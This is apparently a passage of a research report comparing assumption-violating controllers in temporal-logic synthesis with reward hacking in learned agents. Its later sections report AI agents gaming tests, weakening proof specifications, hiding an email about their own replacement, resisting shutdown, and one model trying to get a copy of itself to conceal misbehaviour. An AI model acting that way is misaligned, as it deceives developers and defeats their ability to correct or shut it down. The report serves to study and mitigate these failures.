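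Aminof and colleagues use an example from *Star Wars* to show that the goal has to be φ, not E → φ. The droid C-3PO loads boxes onto a ship and can lift 30 kilograms per step. It knows that its captors will dismantle it if it stops loading while boxes remain, or if the ship has to leave before it has finished. It also knows that it will be rescued two steps after it sees Luke Skywalker. Its goal is to avoid being dismantled until it is rescued. It cannot ensure this, but a best-effort strategy keeps loading as long as success is still possible.

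Now suppose the goal is the implication E → φ, and consider captors who start with 40 kilograms of boxes. If the droid loads nothing, they break their own rule and spare it, which makes E false and so, as before, makes the implication true. If it starts loading, they announce that the ship is leaving and dismantle it, which the rules allow. Because of these captors, no strategy that loads at the first step dominates one that does nothing. An idle strategy can therefore be best-effort for E → φ, even though it is certain to fail under the actual rules.

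The algorithm combines two strategies:

- Where the controller can force E → φ, it follows a winning strategy for that implication.
- Elsewhere, it follows a strategy that achieves E and φ together if the environment helps. The algorithm first rules out environment moves after which the environment could no longer guarantee E.

For LTL, this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same bound as ordinary synthesis. An earlier proof implied only a quadruply exponential bound. For goals and assumptions about finite runs, the bound is still doubly exponential, but the algorithm needs only simple graph searches and ordinary finite automata. The paper reports no experiments.

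Best-effort strategies prevent some blocking. In the original maze, with G as the goal and no assumption, the robot cannot force success because the obstacle may stay in the middle column, but success always remains possible with the obstacle's help. A robot that parks in the lower left cell forever can never succeed even with that help, so its strategy is not best-effort.

But the definition does not protect the environment's goals. At the dock, A does not qualify as an assumption, because the other robot cannot guarantee it. Without A, the robot can force G by never leaving, so the only best-effort strategy is to block. The algorithm can also produce blocking when the assumption does qualify, since its winning strategy for E → φ may make E false after the environment takes a risk. In their 2014 survey, Bloem and colleagues likewise credit best-effort strategies with correctness and never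 giving up, but not with cooperation.

### What the stricter definitions cost

A stricter definition leaves some specifications without a solution. This is useful at the dock if both robots' tasks matter, because it exposes a contradiction, but it is a loss if the controlled robot's task matters much more. The cooperation hierarchy avoids this loss by returning a controller whenever A → G is realizable, but that controller may block.

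Stricter definitions can also require more computation and larger controllers. Non-conflicting synthesis was about ten times slower than the standard algorithm in the mazes where blocking was possible. Majumdar and colleagues reply that speed and size don't matter if a controller wins only by making the assumptions fail. This is convincing for those mazes, but not for specifications where a standard tool would have found a good controller anyway.

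Repairing the assumptions allows the standard algorithm to be used, but more accurate assumptions can make the formula harder to handle. De Giacomo and colleagues reduce this difficulty for tasks that end. Their method first handles the task with finite automata, then applies the computationally demanding techniques for infinite runs only to the assumptions. In their experiments it performed much better than standard LTL synthesis, although the advantage depends on keeping the part of the assumptions that needs those techniques small.

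In their survey, Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against their own four aims for a synthesized controller. None met all four, and only three received even partial credit for cooperation. They concluded that the best solution may depend on the application, and that a perfect one might take too many resources to be practical.

### Three controllers under each definition

Three controllers for the request and grant specification illustrate the differences. One never grants, another grants in every round, and the third grants once per request, in the round after the request. The table replaces the original guarantee with one that every request gets a grant in some later round, because assume-guarantee and assume-admissible synthesis find no solution with the original.

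Tests such as well-separation apply to the specification rather than the controller, and this specification fails them. Their row in the table therefore shows the verdicts after the repair that lets an unanswered request satisfy the first assumption. In every other row, A is the original pair of assumptions.

Most definitions do not distinguish between the two controllers that grant. Non-vacuity requires every part of a formula to make a difference, and it distinguishes them when the engineer applies it to G. Quantitative synthesis, which Bloem and colleagues also survey, can distinguish them by penalizing each unnecessary grant.

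| Definition | Never grant | Always grant | Grant once per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → G, plain or strict | Accepts: A fails on every run, and there is no safety guarantee to break | Accepts: G holds on every run | Accepts: G holds on every run |
| A → G with the repaired assumption | Rejects: a client that waits for ever satisfies A, but G fails | Accepts: no request stays unanswered | Accepts: no request stays unanswered |
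| Best-effort controller (D'Ippolito and colleagues) | Rejects: another controller achieves G and keeps A attainable | Accepts: A stays attainable | Accepts: A stays attainable |
| Non-conflicting controller | Rejects: no continuation satisfies A | Accepts: the client can keep asking | Accepts: each grant lets the client ask again |
| Cooperation hierarchy | Lowest of the six correct levels: after a request, neither A nor G is reachable | Second-highest level: G holds on every run and A stays reachable | Second-highest level, for the same reason |
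| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Rejects: no client can achieve A with it | Accepts: a client that asks whenever it is not waiting also succeeds | Accepts: the same client succeeds |
| Rational synthesis, one chosen equilibrium | Accepts: G holds if the client never asks, and the client cannot do better | Accepts: a client that keeps asking achieves A, and G holds | Accepts: a client that keeps asking achieves A, and G holds |
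| Rational synthesis, every equilibrium | Rejects: a client that asks once in vain is also in equilibrium | Accepts: G holds whatever the client does | Accepts: G holds whatever the client does |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | Rejects: granting in every round dominates it | Accepts: it achieves G against every client | Accepts: it achieves G against every client |
| Best-effort strategy for G, without A | Rejects: G is enforceable, but this controller does not enforce it | Accepts: it enforces G | Accepts: it enforces G |
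| Non-vacuity, applied to G | Rejects: one request is enough to violate G | Rejects: the requests make no difference | Accepts: grants stop if requests stop |

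## How this resembles agents that exploit loopholes in their objectives

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem under the names specification gaming and reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) say in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that a model games its specification when it does something that scores highly on an evaluation function but that its developers or users did not intend. Some authors use "reward hacking" for any exploitation of a score, while others use it only for exploitation during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

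*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an early case from circuit design. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator. One of the solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

Assumption-violating controllers arise in the same way, when a search over possible behaviours finds one that meets the formal criterion but defeats its purpose. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds on a formal account by Skalse and co-workers, which compares the reward an agent receives (the proxy) with the objective its designers intended. In the request and grant example, the proxy is A → G and the true objective is for the client to get its grants. The controller that never grants satisfies the proxy perfectly but fails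 the true objective completely.

Neither field seems to have worked out this comparison, so most of what follows is original to this report. *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (2020), a synthesis paper, comes closest to the language of machine learning. It observes that requiring guarantees only when the assumptions hold "creates an incentive" for the system to violate the assumptions.

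The two fields also face a similar choice of remedies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the training environment has bugs or missing constraints. The remedy is a new reward in the first case and a better environment in the second. In synthesis, the corresponding choice is between a stricter criterion for controllers and better assumptions. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary between the two categories fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together specify a task. DeepMind (2020) likewise counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification.

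A more important distinction for the comparison with assumption-violating controllers is whether an agent changes a condition on which its objective depends or exploits a faulty measure of its results. The robot that blocks the maze changes a condition, because its task applies only while the obstacle can keep moving. The evolved circuit exploited a faulty measure, since the oscillation measured as its output came from somewhere else.

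### A button that changes the objective

Soares and colleagues analyse an objective with a condition the agent can influence. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's objective is U_S, which rewards shutting down, if the button is pressed, and otherwise U_N, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals.

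The agent maximizes its expected score, so its choice depends on the relative value of the two cases. Suppose shutting down after a press is worth c, and the agent can choose among three first actions. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| First action | Value without a press | Chance of a press | Expected score, c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
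| Make a press less likely | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Make a press more likely | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If c is 0, the agent does best by preventing a press, for example by deceiving the programmers. If c is 20, it does best by causing one, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm on purpose to get the programmers to shut it down. They prove that whenever such manipulative actions exist, a low enough c makes it worthwhile to prevent a press and a high enough c makes it worthwhile to cause one.

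In this example, the agent gains nothing overall from either manipulation if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulating lowers the agent's score by only 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to 9.775–10.025. The designer therefore has to set c more precisely as manipulation becomes easier.

The implication A → G can be read as a score of the same kind, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If A fails, the score is 1 whatever the controller does.

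The implication does not always reward blocking. In the maze, the intended strategy also scores 1 on every run, so it ties with blocking and the solver's ranking decides between them. In the dock example, no run satisfies both A and G, so only the controller that blocks scores 1 on every run.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong proposed a way to remove the incentive to influence the button, called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that preserves the switch and wants neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score after a press is U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a₁:

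f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E is the value the agent expects, given its first action and whether a press occurs. If a press occurs, the correction f adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. If the agent leaves the programmers alone, f is 10 − c, so a press is worth c + (10 − c) = 10, the same as no press. For each of the other two actions, the value is 9 with or without a press. The agent now leaves the programmers alone whatever c is.

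The agent still shuts down after the button is pressed. By then its second action cannot change f, so the best second action is the one that maximizes U_S.

Soares and colleagues show that the method has two serious flaws. One is that the agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site would write software that ignores the shutdown button if software that obeys it took even slightly more effort. The machinery would then keep running after someone pressed the button. That outcome has very low utility under U_S, but the correction fully offsets the loss.

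The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of U_N given no press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the method was supposed to remove any reason to cause a press.

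*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, accepting the incentive that Soares and colleagues want to avoid. The paper argues that an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it, and that manipulation is a less serious danger than Soares and colleagues suggest. In the table above, the proposal would correspond to a very large c.

### Indifference and non-conflictingness

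Non-conflictingness, which keeps the assumptions attainable after every history, limits the agent's influence over a condition as utility indifference does, but the two methods work differently:

| | Utility indifference | Non-conflictingness |
|---|---|---|
| What the method changes | The score after a press | The set of acceptable controllers, while A → G stays the same |
| What it rules out | Paying to make a press more or less likely, in cases like the table above | Making A impossible |
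| What it still allows | Manipulation that costs nothing, and the arm that presses after tails | Making A very unlikely, or making A certain |
| What it requires | Probabilities for the results of each action | A model of every move open to the environment |
| When it applies | On average over the possible outcomes | After every history that can occur |

Non-conflictingness applies after every history, so it avoids the problem with the machinery. Let A be "the programmers press the button" and G be "the agent and everything it has built stop". The implication A → G alone allows a controller that disables the button. A non-conflicting controller must keep it possible for the programmers to press the button and must stop everything when they do, so it cannot build machinery that ignores the button, however much effort that would save.

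Giving shutdown this absolute priority has a drawback. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

Non-conflictingness prevents the controller from making A impossible to satisfy, but not from making A true, because the designer of a reactive system usually has no objection to that. With a shutdown button, the designer wants the agent neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. A designer could add a second requirement, that as long as nobody has pressed the button, some continuation without a press remains. This would rule out the arm in the coin example, since after tails the arm makes a press inevitable. But it would allow an arm that presses with 99% probability because, like non-conflictingness, it only concerns what remains possible. Utility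 indifference takes probabilities into account, but would still encourage the agent to build such an arm.

### Rewards for satisfying a formula

Some researchers train agents by rewarding them for satisfying a temporal-logic formula. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed this partly as an answer to reward hacking. Its reward is a number that measures how well a run satisfies the formula, and the paper reports that robots learned better behaviour faster than with hand-designed rewards. But an agent can still exploit the formula itself. If the formula contains "if p then q", the agent can satisfy that part by never letting p occur.

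In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot receives a request whenever it passes the front desk. It gets a reward of 1 at the end of the day if the formula always (request → eventually delivery) holds. Once trained, it completes a delivery with a probability of 0.9. Its expected reward is therefore 0.9 if it passes the desk once, but 1 if it takes another corridor and never receives a request.

Avoiding the desk is even more attractive early in training. If an untrained robot completes only 20% of its deliveries, passing the desk earns 0.2 on average, compared with 1 for staying away. The robot may therefore learn to avoid requests before it learns to make deliveries.

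The designer could add a bonus b for each delivery. The trained robot would then earn 0.9 + 0.9b by passing the desk once, which is better than avoiding it if b is more than about 0.11. For the untrained robot, b would have to be more than 4. But with a bonus that large, the trained robot would gain by passing the desk repeatedly to collect requests, so b, like c in the shutdown example, can be too high as well as too low.

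Vacuity checks for finished designs already test for this loophole, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls antecedent failure. They replace the "then" part of the formula with "false". If the formula still holds, the "then" part made no difference.

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) applies this test to trained agents. In one experiment, an agent crosses FrozenLake, a standard grid on which it must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula also requires the agent to visit a square marked *reset* at some point after it enters one marked *act*. Two paths of eight moves reach the goal safely. One visits *act* and then *reset*, while the other avoids *act*, so the rule about *reset* never applies. An ordinary evaluation would give both paths the same score.

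Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and measured how often the *reset* rule made no difference on successful runs. He compared each agent with others that had nearly the same success rate and task score:

- With a single reward at the end for satisfying the formula, the rule was irrelevant more often than in comparable agents in 44 of 50 cases. The average difference was 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325).
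- With extra rewards for progress towards satisfying the formula, it was irrelevant less often than in comparable agents, by 0.165 on average.
- With only the ordinary task reward, there was no clear difference.

Bacchiani proves that the first two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference must come from which of several equally good policies the training finds. The GR(1) solver's ranking determined a similar choice in the maze.

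In another experiment, a simulated taxi had to visit a maintenance location after any maintenance warning. With all three rewards, every trained agent avoided the situation that triggers the warning, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents would make the visit. Bacchiani attributes this to the layout of the task, since the choice of reward made no difference.

He also tested a gridworld that DeepMind researchers designed to study interruption. The agent can press a button that disables its interruption mechanism, and the ordinary task reward favours pressing it. With that reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button. With rewards based on a formula that forbids pressing it, none did. These agents satisfied the whole formula only half the time, but that was the best possible result in that random environment. The experiment demonstrates the incentive to prevent shutdown in agents far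 simpler than those Soares and colleagues had in mind.

Bacchiani could show that better alternatives existed because all of these environments are small enough for exact calculation. Among equally successful agents, he found that the reward affected how often a rule went unused only in FrozenLake. He repeated that experiment with a different learning algorithm and other settings, so the result is probably not an accident of one training run, but it is weak evidence about larger agents.

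### Models that change what they have to prove

The loophole also appears when developers train language models to write programs that a verifier can prove correct. A program's specification has preconditions, which are the assumptions the program may make about its inputs, and postconditions, which are the results it must achieve. These correspond to A and G, respectively. If the precondition is "false", no input satisfies it, so any program meets the specification.

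*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write such specifications and gives no reward for the precondition "false" or the postcondition "true". Without this rule, an empty specification that the verifier accepts could get a higher reward than a meaningful one that the verifier cannot prove, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the specification in advance and trains models to write the program and its proof. The reward includes an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original, because a model could otherwise "change the question" by weakening a postcondition or excluding difficult inputs. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, an honest partial proof between 0 and 1, and a proof that works only for an altered specification between −1 and 0.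 A submission that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2, which is worse than submitting nothing.

These models change the written condition, whereas a blocking controller leaves the specification alone and changes the situation it describes. The audit would not have caught the robot in the maze, because the robot's specification stayed as the engineer wrote it.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that its model learned to produce short programs that satisfied the given specifications without solving the intended tasks. The verifier correctly accepted these programs because the specifications were too weak. This failure involved no assumptions about the environment. The proposed remedy is to remove weak specifications from the training data.

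### Language-model agents

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models in eight settings where the models could score well by doing something unintended. Two of the settings resemble assumption violation.

In the customer service setting, a model answers questions from simulated customers, some friendly and some hostile, and is supposed to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The model influences whether customers give a rating, so it can avoid bad ones by leaving out the link when a customer is hostile. The measure of gaming is how much more often the model omits the link with hostile customers than with friendly ones.

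In the email setting, a model decides which emails its user should read. One email suggests replacing the email assistant, which is the model itself. In a comparison version, the email suggests replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. The researchers measure how much more often the model hides the email about its own replacement. Hiding that email resembles preventing a shutdown, since a user who doesn't see the suggestion is less likely to replace the model.

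The other settings mostly involve faulty measures. In two of them, the model works on programming problems in which one test requires a wrong answer, and it games the task by submitting code that passes every test. In another, it reaches a sales quota by recording an invalid sale.

Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Average rates were highest on the easy programming problems, the sales task, and a multiple-choice task that reveals which wrong answer will score well. On average, models gamed less often in the two settings that most closely match assumption violation than in these three.

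The study also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the overall rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which include customer service and email. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect the large share of programming tasks in training.

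Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit lowered the exploitation rate for every model except one whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed less in the programming settings. The researchers note that developers usually don't know every possible exploit in advance, so such instructions would probably help less in practice. The models in the study date mostly from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

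METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

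The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The model exploited weaknesses in the tests and did not remove a condition of its task, so its behaviour only distantly resembles assumption violation. The scoring problem is a closer match, because a designer of a reactive system also has to decide how to score runs on which A fails. The implication counts them all as successes, but the alternative scoring that Bloem and colleagues proposed does not. As in METR's evaluation, this choice can make a system look excellent or useless.

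### What synthesis can check in advance

A synthesis tool has an explicit specification and a complete model of the game, so it can find a loophole before anyone builds the controller. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* shows the engineer the positions from which the controller can force an assumption to fail. In its two-robot example, changing the specification removed every such position and kept the specification realizable. The paper adds that the designer may sometimes intend the controller to force a violation, for instance after an input that cannot occur in the real environment.

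A synthesized controller is easier to analyse than a language-model agent, because its behaviour is fixed and, if it is small enough, an engineer can inspect all of it. Nobody has as complete a model of the agent's surroundings as of the controller's, and the agent's objective is only partly explicit. Its behaviour depends on what it learned from many different rewards, which its developers cannot extract as a formula. Training also depends on chance. In Bacchiani's experiment, agents with the same reward and environment ended up on different paths, so testing one agent doesn't establish how another will behave.

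A trained agent also needs less influence over its environment than a blocking controller does. A blocking controller has to make the assumption fail against every possible environment, because synthesis accepts only a strategy that always wins. A trained agent can benefit from making a condition fail slightly more often. For example, a customer service model improves its average rating by withholding the rating link from half of its hostile customers. A check only for agents that can make the condition impossible would miss this model.

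Explanations are also more reliable in synthesis, because the synthesis algorithm produces the transition labels and the controller cannot alter them. Maoz and Ringert could tell from these labels that their Lego forklift was obstructing its environment. They wanted a tool that would find such cases automatically and let the engineer decide whether they were acceptable. A language model's nearest equivalent to the labels is its written reasoning. METR regards OpenAI's decision not to train against that reasoning as a good sign, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But in some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

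### Remedies that could carry over

The test for vacuity is the easiest to transfer, and Bacchiani has already applied it to trained agents. It requires a formula and a record of which events occurred on each run. For large systems, he suggests estimating the results from a sample of runs. Determining whether an agent could have succeeded without avoiding the condition is harder, because the exact calculation is feasible only in small environments. He recommends adding tests that force the condition to occur, and choosing agents that have shown how they behave when it does.

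He also warns against the shortcut of weakening part of the formula, retraining the agent and seeing whether its behaviour changes. An agent that always satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. A difference between the two trained agents may therefore be accidental.

The check for well-separation determines whether a controller can force the environment to break its assumptions. Developers could adapt it for learned agents by training a second agent in the same environment and rewarding it only for making the condition fail, though this test does not appear in the work discussed here. In the hospital example, the second agent would quickly learn to avoid the front desk, which would reveal the loophole. The test needs a realistic simulator, and training might miss a loophole that exists, whereas the check in synthesis gives a definite answer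 for the modelled game.

A counterpart to non-conflictingness would require that the condition can still come true from every situation the agent enters. Developers of a trained agent would have to estimate whether this holds, and would probably want a minimum probability rather than a bare possibility. They would also need to know how people and other systems respond to the agent. The customer service setting requires no such estimate, because the software can send the rating link itself after every conversation. Taking the condition out of the agent's control is the simplest remedy where practical. Ma and colleagues do much the same when they fix the specification before the model starts work.

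Synthesis can also pass its loophole on to a learning agent through a shield, a component that blocks the agent's unsafe actions. Engineers can synthesize a shield from assumptions and guarantees, and it allows any action that keeps the system in a winning state. But in GR(1) synthesis, a state can count as winning because the controller can make an assumption fail from there, and a shield built on such states would let the agent enter them. This follows from the definition of a winning state and is not a reported failure. An engineer could guard against it by first checking that the shield's specification is well-separated.
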